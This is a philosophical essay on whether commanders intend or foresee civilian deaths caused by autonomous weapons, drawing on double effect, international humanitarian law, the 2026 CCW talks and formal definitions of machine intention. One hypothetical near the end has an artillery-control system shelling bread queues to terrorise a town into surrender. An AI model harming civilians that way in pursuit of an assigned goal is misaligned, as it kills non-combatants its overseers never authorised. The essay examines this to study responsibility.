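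Terror Bomber does wrong without picking anyone out, which shows that double effect concerns the intention to hit civilians. This helps Wood, because the objection depended on the drone's having picked out the cleaner. The sentry picked him out too, and nobody would put her in the same class as Terror Bomber.

But the sentry does not know that she is shooting a civilian, whereas the commander knows that some of the people the drone shoots will be civilians. Suppose a man saws through a stack of planks knowing that three of them belong to Smith, though he cannot tell which. He meant to cut every plank in the stack and knew that some were Smith's, so he cannot say that he did not mean to cut any of Smith's planks. Now suppose that he cuts only his own planks, but his saw sometimes jumps and gouges Smith's table. He may expect this, but cutting the table is not part of what he set out to do.

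The cleaner's death could resemble either case. If the commander's plan is to shoot people with rifles, the drone's mistake is like the saw jumping. If her plan is to shoot whoever the drone picks, the cleaner is like one of Smith's planks. She would describe her plan the first way, but that description may be self-serving.

### The closeness problem

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) illustrates how self-serving such descriptions can be. A fat man leading a party of explorers out of a cave gets stuck in its mouth. Floodwater is rising behind them, and they have a stick of dynamite. They might use it and then explain that they did not want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Foot thought that defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would have trouble saying where to draw the line. If they count anything very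 close to what we aim at as part of our aim, they need to say how close it has to be.

Jonathan Bennett argued that Terror Bomber could use a similar excuse, since he needs the civilians only to look dead. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, replies that Terror Bomber makes them look dead by killing them, so killing them is still his means. Delaney finds a case of Mark Johnston's more difficult. An enemy inside an impregnable fortress will surrender if his screens show nuclear weapons going off over civilian targets, but the screens cannot show whether anyone has died. The attackers therefore need only the explosions, not the deaths. If double effect treats those deaths as side effects, it permits something very like terror bombing. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that if intended means include only what is strictly necessary to the plan, the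 doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive".

Delaney answers that some effects are so tightly linked that a rational person cannot intend one without intending the other. On this view, anyone who intends to explode a nuclear weapon over a town also intends to kill the people there, however much he regrets it. Delaney admits that this idea of a tight link is vague. Bennett's rough test was whether an ordinary person could conceive of getting one effect without the other. Such a person can easily imagine more accurate bombs, but putting someone back together after blowing him to pieces is sheer fantasy.

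Under Bennett's test, we can't seriously say that the drone was meant only to put bullets through the cleaner's head and not to kill him. But we can easily imagine software that distinguishes a mop from a rifle, so killing the soldiers is not tightly linked to killing cleaners. Closeness can therefore extend an intention from shooting someone to killing him, but it cannot show that the commander intended to shoot this person, or to shoot civilians, in the first place.

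According to Wood, some scholars and the International Criminal Court would say that even the bomb breaks the rule of discrimination, because it cannot destroy the command centre without killing the civilians in it. Wood rejects this reading of the rule because it would let an army protect any target by filling it with hostages. That is a good reason to reject it, but it doesn't show what the bomber intends. Delaney calls it "backsolving" to decide first what is permissible and then classify effects as intended or foreseen to fit.

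Disapproval may affect people's judgments of intention without their noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe which found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. Our horror at a machine shooting a cleaner is therefore weak evidence that the commander intended to harm the cleaner.

Delaney offers a better argument that she did. Suppose a pilot can find a small store of plutonium only by detecting the body heat of civilians near it, so he aims his bombs at them. Delaney argues that the pilot intends their deaths, even though he doesn't want them to die, because he has made them his targets. Fishermen do something similar when they catch tuna by casting nets over the dolphins that swim above. Delaney accepts that reasonable people could disagree about both cases.

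The drone also points its weapon at a civilian, but the pilot needs the civilians to be there to find the plutonium. The commander has no use for the cleaners, and her attack would go just as well if they all stayed at home that day.

### Direct and indirect agency

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) revises double effect to focus on whether involving the victim is useful to the person acting. His test is whether she intends to affect the victim in some way that then brings harm, even if she does not intend the harm itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his distinction, in direct agency she deliberately involves the victim in something because his involvement serves her purpose, and at least part of the harm comes from this. In indirect agency, either she intends no such involvement or the involvement she intends does not contribute to the harm.

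Someone can be a direct agent of harm without needing the harm itself. The explorers are direct agents because they clear the exit by blowing up the man who is blocking it, whether or not they need him dead. Johnston's attackers are direct agents too, because they subject a town to a nuclear explosion to frighten the enemy. Strategic Bomber is an indirect agent because his plan does not require anything to happen to the people around the factory. Quinn thinks direct agency is harder to justify because it treats the victim as available for someone else's purposes. In his view it can still be justified, but only by a greater benefit than indirect agency would need.

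This seems to make the harm to the cleaner indirect, because shooting him does nothing for the commander. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of risky rescues complicates this. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation to save a patient does not intend the patient to die, but she does intend to expose him to a risk of death, because the operation is itself the risk. If he dies, she cannot deny that what she intended for him contributed to his death.

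The commander likewise intends the drone to inspect the people it meets, since it has no other way of finding the soldiers. Inspection exposes the cleaner to a risk he would not face if the drone ignored him, because if the drone mistakes him for a soldier, it kills him. So she does intend something to happen to him that contributes to his death.

But involving the cleaner must also serve the commander's purpose. The surgeon achieves her purpose by operating on the patient, whereas the commander's purpose is to find soldiers, and she would find them just as well if there were no cleaners to inspect. She wants the drone to inspect the cleaner and leave him alone. His death still seems to result from indirect agency, though less clearly than a death from the bomb would, because the bomber's plan does not involve the cleaner at all.

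### Four people at the command centre

Suppose the commander launches the drone and it kills four people. The drone shoots an army captain in uniform, and a bullet passes through him and a window and kills an accountant in the office next door. It shoots a cleaner because it misclassifies his mop as a rifle. It also shoots a civilian cook wearing a camouflage jacket the army gave him for warmth.

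The captain's death is the simplest case, because it falls under the commander's general intention to kill the soldiers in the building. Shooting him is direct agency in Quinn's sense, but he is a legitimate target. The accountant is a bystander, like the woman on the road, and his death does not advance the commander's plan.

The cleaner's death does not advance the commander's aim either. She wanted the drone to shoot people carrying rifles, so it failed by her standard when it shot him. If she had been watching and seen the mop, she would have called the drone off. Foot describes a similar attitude in the driver of a runaway tram, who steers away from five men towards a track with only one. If that man finds a foothold in the side of the tunnel and survives, the driver does not jump down and kill him with a crowbar.

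The cleaner seems much more like a target than the accountant does, partly because the software tracks him and not the accountant, and the drone might well fire again if it missed him. But the commander gains nothing if the drone keeps targeting him, and its doing so does not show that she wanted him dead.

The cook's case is different because the drone was searching for people in combat dress and correctly detected that he was wearing some. The fault lies in a target profile that covers civilians as well as soldiers, so it matters what the commander knew about the profile. If she had no idea that any civilians wore these jackets, she made the same sort of mistake as the sentry, only earlier and about a kind of clothing instead of a particular man. She did not intend to shoot civilians and may not have foreseen that it would happen.

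But suppose she knew about the jackets and used the profile anyway, because it was the only way to be sure of shooting every soldier. She then intended the drone to shoot everyone in camouflage, knowing that this included the kitchen staff, so the cook is like one of Smith's planks in the stack.

Herod's order in the Gospel of Matthew is a more extreme example. He wanted to kill one child but did not know which, so he ordered his soldiers to kill every boy of two or under in and around Bethlehem. It would be absurd to say that he merely foresaw the deaths of the others. He might have spared them if he had known which child he was looking for, but killing them all was how he made sure that child died. If he had sent the soldiers to a particular house and they had gone next door by mistake, the death there would have been more like the cleaner's.

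Herod included the other boys because any of them might have been the child he wanted to kill, and the commander includes everyone in camouflage for the same reason. This makes it plausible to call the cook's death direct agency. Someone could object that shooting the cook does not serve the commander's purpose, because the cook is not a soldier, but killing the other boys did not bring Herod any closer to killing that child either. The comparison concerns only what each man intends, since Herod had no legitimate target.

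Wood treats both kinds of error alike. He holds that an anti-tank weapon that detects engine noise or ground vibration may still be lawful to use near farm or construction machinery if destroying the enemy's armour is important enough, no more discriminating weapon is available and the risk to civilians is not excessive. This is reasonable if the commander expects little civilian machinery in the area and the weapon occasionally mistakes it for armour. It is less convincing if a tractor's vibrations match the target profile and she knows there are tractors in the fields, because the weapon would then be doing what she had set it to do when it struck one.

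The difference between the cleaner and the cook also depends on how well the commander knows the weapon. The first time the drone shoots someone holding a mop, everyone can call it a misreading. But once a commander knows, as Wood's does before launch, that the drone regularly mistakes mops for rifles, she is in effect using a profile that covers people with mops, however that profile is specified.

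Even so, we can ask whether shooting at doubtful cases helps her plan succeed. If a fault makes the drone shoot cleaners without helping it find soldiers, their deaths remain side effects. But if she set the drone to fire at anything that could be a rifle, she would be using the shooting of people who might not be soldiers to make sure that no armed soldier escaped, and the cleaner's position would be much closer to the cook's.

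Even if the cleaner's death is only a side effect, that may do little to justify the commander's strike. *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War* (Trumbull 2023) argues that double effect cannot justify attacks that will foreseeably harm innocent civilians, because people forfeit their right to life only by doing something morally relevant. Neither the cleaner nor the accountant has done so. If Trumbull is right, showing that the cleaner's death is morally like the accountant's does not justify either death.

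### Honest mistakes

Soldiers have always shot people by mistake, but Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, finds that lawyers have paid surprisingly little attention to whether a soldier breaks the rule of discrimination by killing a civilian he honestly believes is a fighter. They usually ask whether the attacker took every feasible precaution, and many mistaken attacks fail that test. The legal consequences are much less clear when an attacker takes every feasible precaution and still hits civilians.

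Some scholars hold that such an attack breaks the rule anyway. They point out that Additional Protocol I mentions the attacker's state of mind when it defines its gravest breaches, but not when it states the basic rule. Others reply that directing an attack at civilians already implies some intention to do so. Pacholska finds modest support for this reply. In 2005 a commission judging claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found no sign that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the High Court in London described the rule as a prohibition of intentional attacks on civilians. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also treat the attacker's intention or honest belief as relevant.

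Compensation is poor evidence either way, because governments often pay victims without admitting legal responsibility. The United States did so after its 2015 air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, even though many people considered the strike an obvious violation. Pacholska concludes that it is defensible to hold that an honest and reasonable mistake does not break the rule.

Pacholska applies this to an imaginary military base with an automated defence system. The system looks for people who carry weapons, come within a certain distance of the base and show signs of hostile intent, such as ignoring warnings or avoiding roads. One night, villagers fleeing an attack by an armed group approach through the fields. They carry machetes for protection and do not respond to the lights and recorded warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they wrongly confirm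 that the villagers are hostile, and she authorises fire. Pacholska holds that the commander has not broken the law if she could not feasibly have done more, and that it makes no difference whether the false information came from the software or the sentries.

In the other version, a fully autonomous system fires without any such check. Pacholska finds that the commander breached both the duty to take precautions and the rule of discrimination, because she did not do everything feasible to verify the target. The commander's wrongful conduct was deciding to use the system.

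The villagers are more like the cook than the cleaner. They really were carrying blades, keeping off the road and ignoring the warnings. The system could detect all of this correctly and still be wrong about who they were, much as the sentries were. The fault behind such a death would lie in a part of the system other than the sensors.

But the commander who trusted her sentries believed that these people were attackers. Wood's commander expects the drone to shoot three to five civilians, so she does not believe that everyone it shoots will be a soldier. She is less like a sentry who unknowingly mistakes a mop for a rifle than like an officer who posts many sentries, knowing that a few of them will shoot the wrong people. Because the officer expects those deaths, he needs a justification for them, even though an individual sentry may have an excuse for a death she did not expect.

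The drone case has no sentry, only the commander who expected the errors. The law judges commanders on the information they reasonably had at the time. Wood uses this rule to explain why pilots cannot be expected to recognise every wounded soldier. It does little to help Wood's commander in the cleaner's case, because she knew that the drone tended to shoot people carrying mops.

Pacholska also endorses a stricter standard from Tim McFarland and Jai Galliott. To meet their obligations under the rule of discrimination, the people who decide on an attack must be able to foresee that an autonomous weapon will engage only lawful targets. Wood's commander clearly fails this test, since she foresees that the weapon will engage some unlawful targets. Taken literally, though, the standard seems too strict, because an officer cannot foresee that human sentries will shoot only lawful targets either.

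A more reasonable question is what the commander could have done about the errors she expected. The officer can train his sentries and order them to look twice before they fire. Wood's commander might be able to make the drone shoot only people in combat dress. If she could have done this without letting any soldiers escape and did not bother, the cleaner's death was not an honest and reasonable mistake, even though she never intended it.

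## The case that nobody intends or foresees the particular strike

The commander on the farmland never saw the lorry and did not want to hit it. Someone may still be behind the driver's death, even if the commander neither intended nor foresaw it and the munition cannot intend anything. Those are three separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. A farmer who sets fire to his stubble may kill a tramp asleep in it without intending or foreseeing the death, but he still lit the fire that caused it.

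### The user does not know what the weapon will hit

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) sets out the argument that the user does not intend the particular strike. Someone who fires an ordinary weapon chooses a specific target, such as an armoured vehicle on a street corner, and attacks it immediately. The user of an autonomous weapon supplies only a target description, an area and a period, so she does not know which vehicle it will attack, or exactly where or when. On this argument, her decision is too general for her to intend each attack.

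The ICRC thinks this matters even when the target is lawful. Suppose a weapon built to attack soldiers kills one who is sitting alone by a stream. The weapon fires because he matches its target profile, but nobody decided that this soldier should die in these circumstances, so nobody can give a reason for killing him. A human gunner might have held her fire. The ICRC therefore wants a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack, and does not think it is enough that people built the weapon and switched it on.

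Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, replies that killing in war has long been this impersonal. An artillery operator fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions, and it may kill any of the soldiers there or none. If it kills one man and not his neighbour, that is because he was a combatant in the wrong place. Leveringhaus calls a machine's selection of one combatant over another a "micro-choice" and sees no moral difference between that selection and where the shell happens to land. People who lay mines know even less, since they cannot say who will set off a mine or in what year.

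This reply shows that attackers have long killed people they could not identify. It is less effective against those who, like Leveringhaus, want a human being who could still hold back. Soldiers have often declined to fire at an enemy they were ordered to attack. NATO's pilots over Kosovo flew at 15,000 feet and never saw the people they bombed, but each still had to decide to release the bombs. Once an autonomous weapon is on its way without a supervisor, nobody can revise the decision to kill. Leveringhaus accepts that a large enough reduction in casualties could outweigh the loss of this chance to hold back, because sparing a lawful target is an act of mercy that the attacker does not owe him.

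None of this takes the lorry driver's death outside double effect. A person can have a general intention to hit whatever fits a description. Terror Bomber, for example, intends to kill civilians without having any particular ones in mind. The commander did not intend this particular driver's death, but that would also be true if she had set her munitions to hunt lorries.

### Whether anyone foresaw the death

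The claim about foresight has a similar weakness. Strategic Bomber does not know who lives around the factory, yet both sides of the debate count those deaths as foreseen. If foresight required knowing who the victims would be, he would foresee none of the deaths, and double effect would apply to very little. Similarly, a fairground owner who knows that her big wheel sheds a bolt every few weeks cannot predict that one will hit Mr Okafor on Saturday, but she could hardly claim that his injury was unforeseen.

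A better argument is that the commander could not foresee even this kind of death. The ICRC points out that even after testing machine-learning software, developers may not be able to tell how it gets from an input to an output, and that it may have learned something they did not intend. If the software keeps learning after launch, it will no longer be the version they tested. The ICRC thinks this would effectively break the link between what the user intended and what happened. Longer missions add to the uncertainty, because far more can change during a two-day patrol than during a ten-minute flight.

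Leveringhaus imagines an armed robot in an occupied town. After a child throws a rock at it, the robot's software learns to treat children as threats. The officer who sent the robot out may never have imagined that it would learn this. But Leveringhaus observes that people who deploy an unpredictable weapon know it is likely to do something they have not foreseen. They have chosen to expose everyone near it to that risk.

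This makes the officer answerable for the risk, but it does not show that the officer foresaw the deaths. Knowing that something unexpected may happen is different from expecting it. A parent who lends a teenager the car, for example, knows that a crash is possible but does not foresee one.

How much a commander foresees depends on what she knows about the weapon. Wood's commander expects her drone to shoot three to five civilians by mistake, so she foresees those deaths in the ordinary sense. A commander who has heard only that the software "sometimes gets it wrong" foresees a risk but doesn't know how large it is or who faces it. If careful tests had shown the munitions ignoring every kind of lorry, a commander who knew the results would not have foreseen the driver's death.

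The ICRC's demand that a commander assess every possible strike in advance leaves little room for that defence, because she must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. For example, a road that is empty at noon may be full when the market closes, and a proper assessment would take that traffic into account. On this view, if she could not tell what the weapon might hit because the zone was too large or the weapon too opaque, she should not have launched it, so her defence amounts to admitting a different fault.

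### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody may be responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. He starts from the premise that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths. The designers may not be to blame, because they built the weapon to choose for itself and may have warned that it would sometimes choose badly. The commander could agree to take the blame, but blaming her seems unfair if the weapon's choices really are its own. Nobody can punish the machine, because nothing we did to it would make it suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can act outside their officers' control but are not fully responsible for what they do. He concludes that it is wrong to use the weapon if no one can be responsible for what it does.

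This argument works only if the weapon is enough of an agent to take responsibility away from the commander, but not enough of one to bear any itself. The farmland munitions, which compare shapes with a profile, are far from being agents of that kind. Wood and Gaeta would reject the argument because they hold that the person who uses the weapon carries out the attack.

In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) accepts that these weapons can be unpredictable but denies that this leaves a gap in moral responsibility. Miller holds that officials and commanders who deploy such a weapon are morally responsible for any unjust harm it does if they knew, or should have known, that the results would be unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller compares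 this to an ordinary drone strike on a man burying a bomb. A soldier reports him, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires, and they are jointly responsible for killing him. Miller allows that there may still be a gap in legal responsibility, since a court might be unable to convict anyone involved.

States can also accept responsibility when no individual was acting on their behalf. Leveringhaus cites Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage. Prosecutors charged him with murdering seventeen civilians. The United States compensated those affected, although Bales had acted outside the chain of command. This shows that a state can owe victims something without being to blame, though compensation may not satisfy a family that wants to know who was at fault.

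Leveringhaus also questions Sparrow's premise. Some philosophers judge a killing by the killer's state of mind, while others judge it by whether the victim had become liable to attack. On the second view, destroying the launcher and its crew could be permissible even if nobody were responsible for it. The driver was not liable to attack, so his death needs a justification whether or not we can find someone to blame.

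The responsibility gap is therefore a poor guide to what anyone intended. Steven Green's superiors shared the blame for murders they did not intend, and the same could be true of the people who launched the munitions. Even if Sparrow were right that nobody could be blamed for the driver's death, we would still not know whether the launch was permissible.

### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that something would still be wrong even if a weapon made no mistakes and its user accepted full responsibility for every strike. One of their examples is a racist who joins an army fighting a just war because the enemy soldiers mostly belong to an ethnic group he hates. He follows every rule and kills only lawful targets, but he kills out of hatred. Most of us find this disturbing, which suggests that a soldier's reasons for killing matter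 even when his targets are lawful.

Purves and colleagues hold that a machine cannot kill for good reasons, even though it does not hate anyone. They argue that moral judgement requires abilities that robots lack, such as moral imagination or the ability to see that a fact counts morally for or against an act. In their view, it is therefore morally problematic to give robots work that calls for moral judgement.

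Like double effect, this argument makes the rightness of an act depend partly on the reason behind it. But unlike the racist, who has a bad reason for killing, the munition has no reasons at all. A mortar shell has none either, and we don't object to it on that ground. We ask about the reasons of the person who fired it, and the commander's reason for attacking launchers seems to cover a launcher parked in an empty field.

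The argument is stronger when the strike depends on a judgement that the commander could not make in advance. Suppose the weapon targets soldiers, and one of them has dropped his rifle and is walking towards the weapon with his arms half raised. Someone has to decide whether he is surrendering. The commander could not have decided this when she activated the weapon, and the machine can only compare his posture with its target profile.

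A natural reply is that human soldiers often kill without much reflection. Leveringhaus doubts that the pilots over Kosovo were thinking mainly about the value of human life when they bombed a set of coordinates. A sentry who shoots at a sudden movement may be acting on little more than training and fear. Purves and colleagues could answer that the sentry is at least capable of caring whom she shoots, and that this capacity sometimes makes soldiers hesitate. That difference is real, but if lawful killing required actual moral reflection every time, much of what soldiers already do would be wrong, and the objection would not be specific to autonomous weapons.

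### Whether automated killing is a moral category of its own

Some philosophers suspect that these arguments make no progress because our moral categories were made for people. A weapon that selects its own targets has some independence but no duties. Its victim does not seem to have been murdered, but he is not simply unlucky either, the way someone struck by lightning is. Perhaps we need a category of automating harm, alongside doing harm and allowing it.

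On this approach, the rules for machines could be stricter than those for soldiers. We may excuse an exhausted conscript who shoots a civilian if he was terrified and had only a second to decide. These excuses don't apply to software, so it would be a mistake to program a weapon to do everything we would forgive in such a soldier.

Treating machines separately also creates a puzzle for double effect. Suppose a general orders his artillery-control system to end a siege as quickly as possible. The system shells bread queues, because frightened townspeople will press the garrison to surrender. A general who ordered this himself would be a Terror Bomber. But here no person planned it, and if the system has no intentions, nobody intended to kill the people in the queues. It would be absurd if leaving the decision to a machine made the shelling permissible.

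One answer is that the victims have a right not to be attacked, whatever happens inside the system, so its designers should build in a ban on attacking civilians. Another depends on what the general knows. If he finds out about the queues and lets the shelling continue, he has made it his means of winning. Before he finds out, we can fault him for telling a machine with heavy guns to get a result without ruling out terrible ways of getting it. We can condemn that as carelessness with dangerous things, without needing a new moral category.

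### When a death is neither intended nor foreseen

Mangan's four conditions apply when someone foresees that an act will have both a good effect and a bad one. If the commander had no reason to expect her munitions to hit a lorry, she foresaw no such bad effect, and double effect neither permits nor forbids the driver's death. The same is true when a pedestrian dies because a motorist's brakes failed, though the motorist may still be at fault if he neglected to have them checked.

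Suppose two commanders use the same munition and each kills a lorry driver. One had spent a month testing it against local farm vehicles, and it had attacked none of them. The other launched it on the day it arrived and assumed that the manufacturer had tested it. Neither intended nor foresaw the death, so double effect cannot distinguish them. But the commander who skipped the tests was negligent, because she should have found out what the munition might hit. If she had known that it misidentified pipes as rocket tubes and launched it anyway without good reason, we would call her reckless.

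Under the distinction between intended and foreseen harm alone, a commander can benefit from ignorance. If she refuses to read the test results, she has fewer expected deaths to weigh against her military gain than if she reads them. Only a separate duty to investigate can correct this. Walzer's demand that attackers take care to reduce the harm they foresee would have to include looking for harm they have not yet foreseen.

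Leveringhaus complains that just war theorists have focused on the distinction between intended and foreseen harm and paid less attention to harm that is neither, although accidents and misdirected strikes kill many civilians. One hypothesis is that precision weapons have made armed forces more reckless, because commanders trust them enough to use them over crowded cities. Leveringhaus fears that autonomous weapons will have the same effect, and asks how anyone could guarantee that an autonomous submarine will not mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. Leveringhaus considers it reckless to deploy such weapons, with few exceptions, such as in extremely remote places.

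Defenders can reply that soldiers are unpredictable too. Leveringhaus answers that machines are unlikely to do any better with present technology, and that a fully armed system can do far more damage than one soldier. The claim about performance dates from 2022, and good test results for a particular weapon in a particular place could overturn it. The claim about damage hardly applies to a small munition that can explode only once.

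Due care therefore varies with the weapon and the place. Miller (2025) applies a precautionary principle to weapons whose workings even their designers do not fully understand. On Miller's account, the risk depends on whether the weapon can go on learning during a mission, how far it can travel, how large a warhead it carries, how good its sensor data are, whether civilians have left the area, and what the war is about. The ICRC adds the ability to switch the weapon off.

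The commander on the farmland did some of this. She limited her munitions to one zone and four hours, and they carried small warheads. But people were using a road through the zone. To judge whether she took due care towards the driver, we would need to know whether she had asked what else on that road might look like a rocket launcher.

### What governments agreed in 2026

Miller denies that autonomous weapons leave a moral responsibility gap, but still wants to prohibit those that operate without a human supervisor. One can therefore want a human link to each strike without accepting Sparrow's argument. Many governments also want such a link and have spent years discussing what it should be.

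In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, assigned a group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument" by consensus. The parties did not decide what kind of instrument it would be, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It would also require states to restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and to stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.

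The draft required users to be able to anticipate roughly what their weapon will do and keep it within limits, but not to choose or know the individual target. That is closer to a standard of foresight and due care than to a requirement that a human intend each strike. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) commented on a later draft, which also required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its view, this requirement and the ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects implement the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

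The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Sari calls it a significant diplomatic breakthrough in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), but thinks its definition leaves important questions open. Earlier drafts covered weapons and components that were "functionally integrated", whereas the final text requires only that they be "operating together". In a network, one sensor might detect a vehicle, a computer elsewhere classify it and a third machine fire, and these roles could change between strikes. Before the law can connect a strike to somebody's intention, it may have to settle which of the people running such a network counts as the user.

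Governments also disagree about what they accepted. In a UN transcript, Turkey states that the report's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

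The treaty's 128 parties met in Geneva in November to decide whether to begin negotiations. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the conference worked by consensus, and JURIST reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument. The states will not decide whether it will be binding until the group has finished drafting it.

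## Whether the machine itself can intend a strike

In the siege example, nobody intended the deaths in the bread queues unless the artillery system did. The system behaved much as Terror Bomber does. It picked targets because hitting them would cause fear, and it would presumably have moved its fire if the queues had moved to another street. Some philosophers think that intending is just behaving this way. Others think that it requires a mind, or at least an ability to act for reasons, and that no weapon has either.

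### Minds and reasons

John Searle argued that a computer can manipulate symbols by following a program without understanding any of them. On a view like this, the artillery system cannot intend anyone's death, because it does not understand what death is. Intending cannot require conscious thought at every moment, since the householder who set the spring gun intends to shoot burglars even while he sleeps. But he is a conscious being who once decided to shoot them, whereas the artillery system has never thought about anything.

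Another demanding view ties intention to reasons. Anscombe looked for people's intentions in the answers they give when asked why they are doing something, and a loitering munition cannot give such an answer. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, distinguishes a weapon that operates autonomously from one that has autonomy. A weapon that operates autonomously acts without supervision but only within limits people set, so it remains an object of its operator's will, however much it has learned from data. To have autonomy, it would have to reflect on its instructions and be able to disagree with them, which Bellaby thinks is well beyond what developers are trying to build.

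Bellaby sets a high standard for having an aim. A dog chasing a rabbit cannot reflect on whether to chase rabbits, yet most of us would say it is trying to catch one. The standard seems better suited to deciding who can be blamed for an act.

Language models make Anscombe's question "Why?" harder to use as a test of intention, because they answer it fluently. A model that recommends bombing a bridge can add that the enemy's supplies cross it. This explanation reveals an intention only if the supplies led the model to recommend the strike, and the model might have given the same explanation even if they hadn't. People also invent reasons after the fact, but we can often detect this by watching what they do next.

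### Aims as patterns of behaviour

Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it, a method he calls the intentional stance. For example, someone playing against a chess computer predicts its moves best by treating it as a player that wants to win and knows the rules. Christian List argues that a machine organised in the right way can be an agent, as companies and states can. A company can pursue a takeover for years and change its plans as rivals respond, although it has no consciousness apart from that of its staff.

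The comparison is limited because when a company intends a takeover, some of its directors usually intend it too, whereas nobody on the general's staff had the idea of frightening the townspeople. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's observation that non-human legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders. The law can question, prosecute or replace those people, but an AI agent may have nobody in that position.

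In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) tested current AI agents for goal-directed behaviour. They report evidence from one experiment that agents kept to a goal through a series of failures, and from the other that agents developed negotiating strategies nobody had programmed. The first behaviour resembles what Bratman's third test requires, adjusting one's conduct until one succeeds.

Dennett's account risks counting too many things as having intentions, such as Wood's thermostat, which keeps the office at 72 degrees whatever the weather. The Harpy searches until it finds a radar and breaks off if the radar goes silent. The loss of the signal it was following explains why it breaks off, even though it acts as if it had got what it wanted. A defender of Dennett can reply that the intentional stance is worth taking only where simpler explanations predict less well, as they do for the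 chess computer.

### A test for intention

Some computer scientists have set aside whether machines have minds and tried to define intention precisely enough to calculate it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. In one example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if only Sibella were, so under this definition he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

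Let *a* be what the agent does, *b* something else it could have done, and U the value it expects overall, allowing for the chances of each result. The agent intends to affect X by doing *a* if, for at least one relevant alternative *b*:

U(*a*) ≤ U(*b*, with X fixed as *a* would have left it)

In other words, once X is settled, the agent has no reason left to prefer *a*.

Sometimes X has to be a group of outcomes. If Louis wants both people dead, making one death certain will not stop him, because he still wants the other. Only the two deaths together pass the test. To exclude irrelevant results, such as broken crockery, the definition counts a group only if removing any of its outcomes would make it fail the test.

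A second step is to identify which result the agent intends. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation values the patient's survival more than the patient's death, so survival is the intended result even if the patient dies.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in this second step. They imagine a program that recommends videos and earns a reward while its user watches. It would earn the most if the user fell asleep with the app running, but it cannot cause this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the program intends this lucky result and not the ordinary watching that it does cause. Ward and colleagues instead apply the test to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. In their example, a spy who sends submarines towards minefields intends them to go east if the mines are in the east, and west if the mines are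 in the west. A weapon searching for launchers could likewise intend to destroy a launcher behind a barn if there is one there.

The definition uses "intend" in the narrow sense that double effect needs, which excludes side effects, even those the agent is certain will happen. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy it, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

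### Two targeting systems

Suppose a rocket launcher stands beside a market, and a targeting system can fire one missile or hold its fire. The missile would destroy the launcher and kill three shoppers, whose deaths would set off a panic in the town. One possible system earns ten points for each military vehicle it destroys. Another earns more points the more civilians panic, and this panic would earn it ten. Both lose one point for each missile they fire. Either system's expected score is nine points if it fires and zero if it holds fire, so both fire.

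Suppose one of these results were certain to happen even if the system held its fire. The table shows how many points the system would then get for holding fire.

| Result certain to happen anyway | Vehicle system | Panic system |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher destroyed | 10 | 0 |
| Shoppers killed | 0 | 10 |
| Panic in the town | 0 | 10 |

A system intends a result if guaranteeing that result, even when the system holds fire, raises the value of holding fire to at least nine, the value of firing. By this test, the vehicle system intends only to destroy the launcher. The panic system intends the panic as its end and the deaths as its means, and the launcher's destruction is incidental. Someone who saw only the missile could not tell which system had fired it, just as Strategic Bomber and Terror Bomber can fly identical raids.

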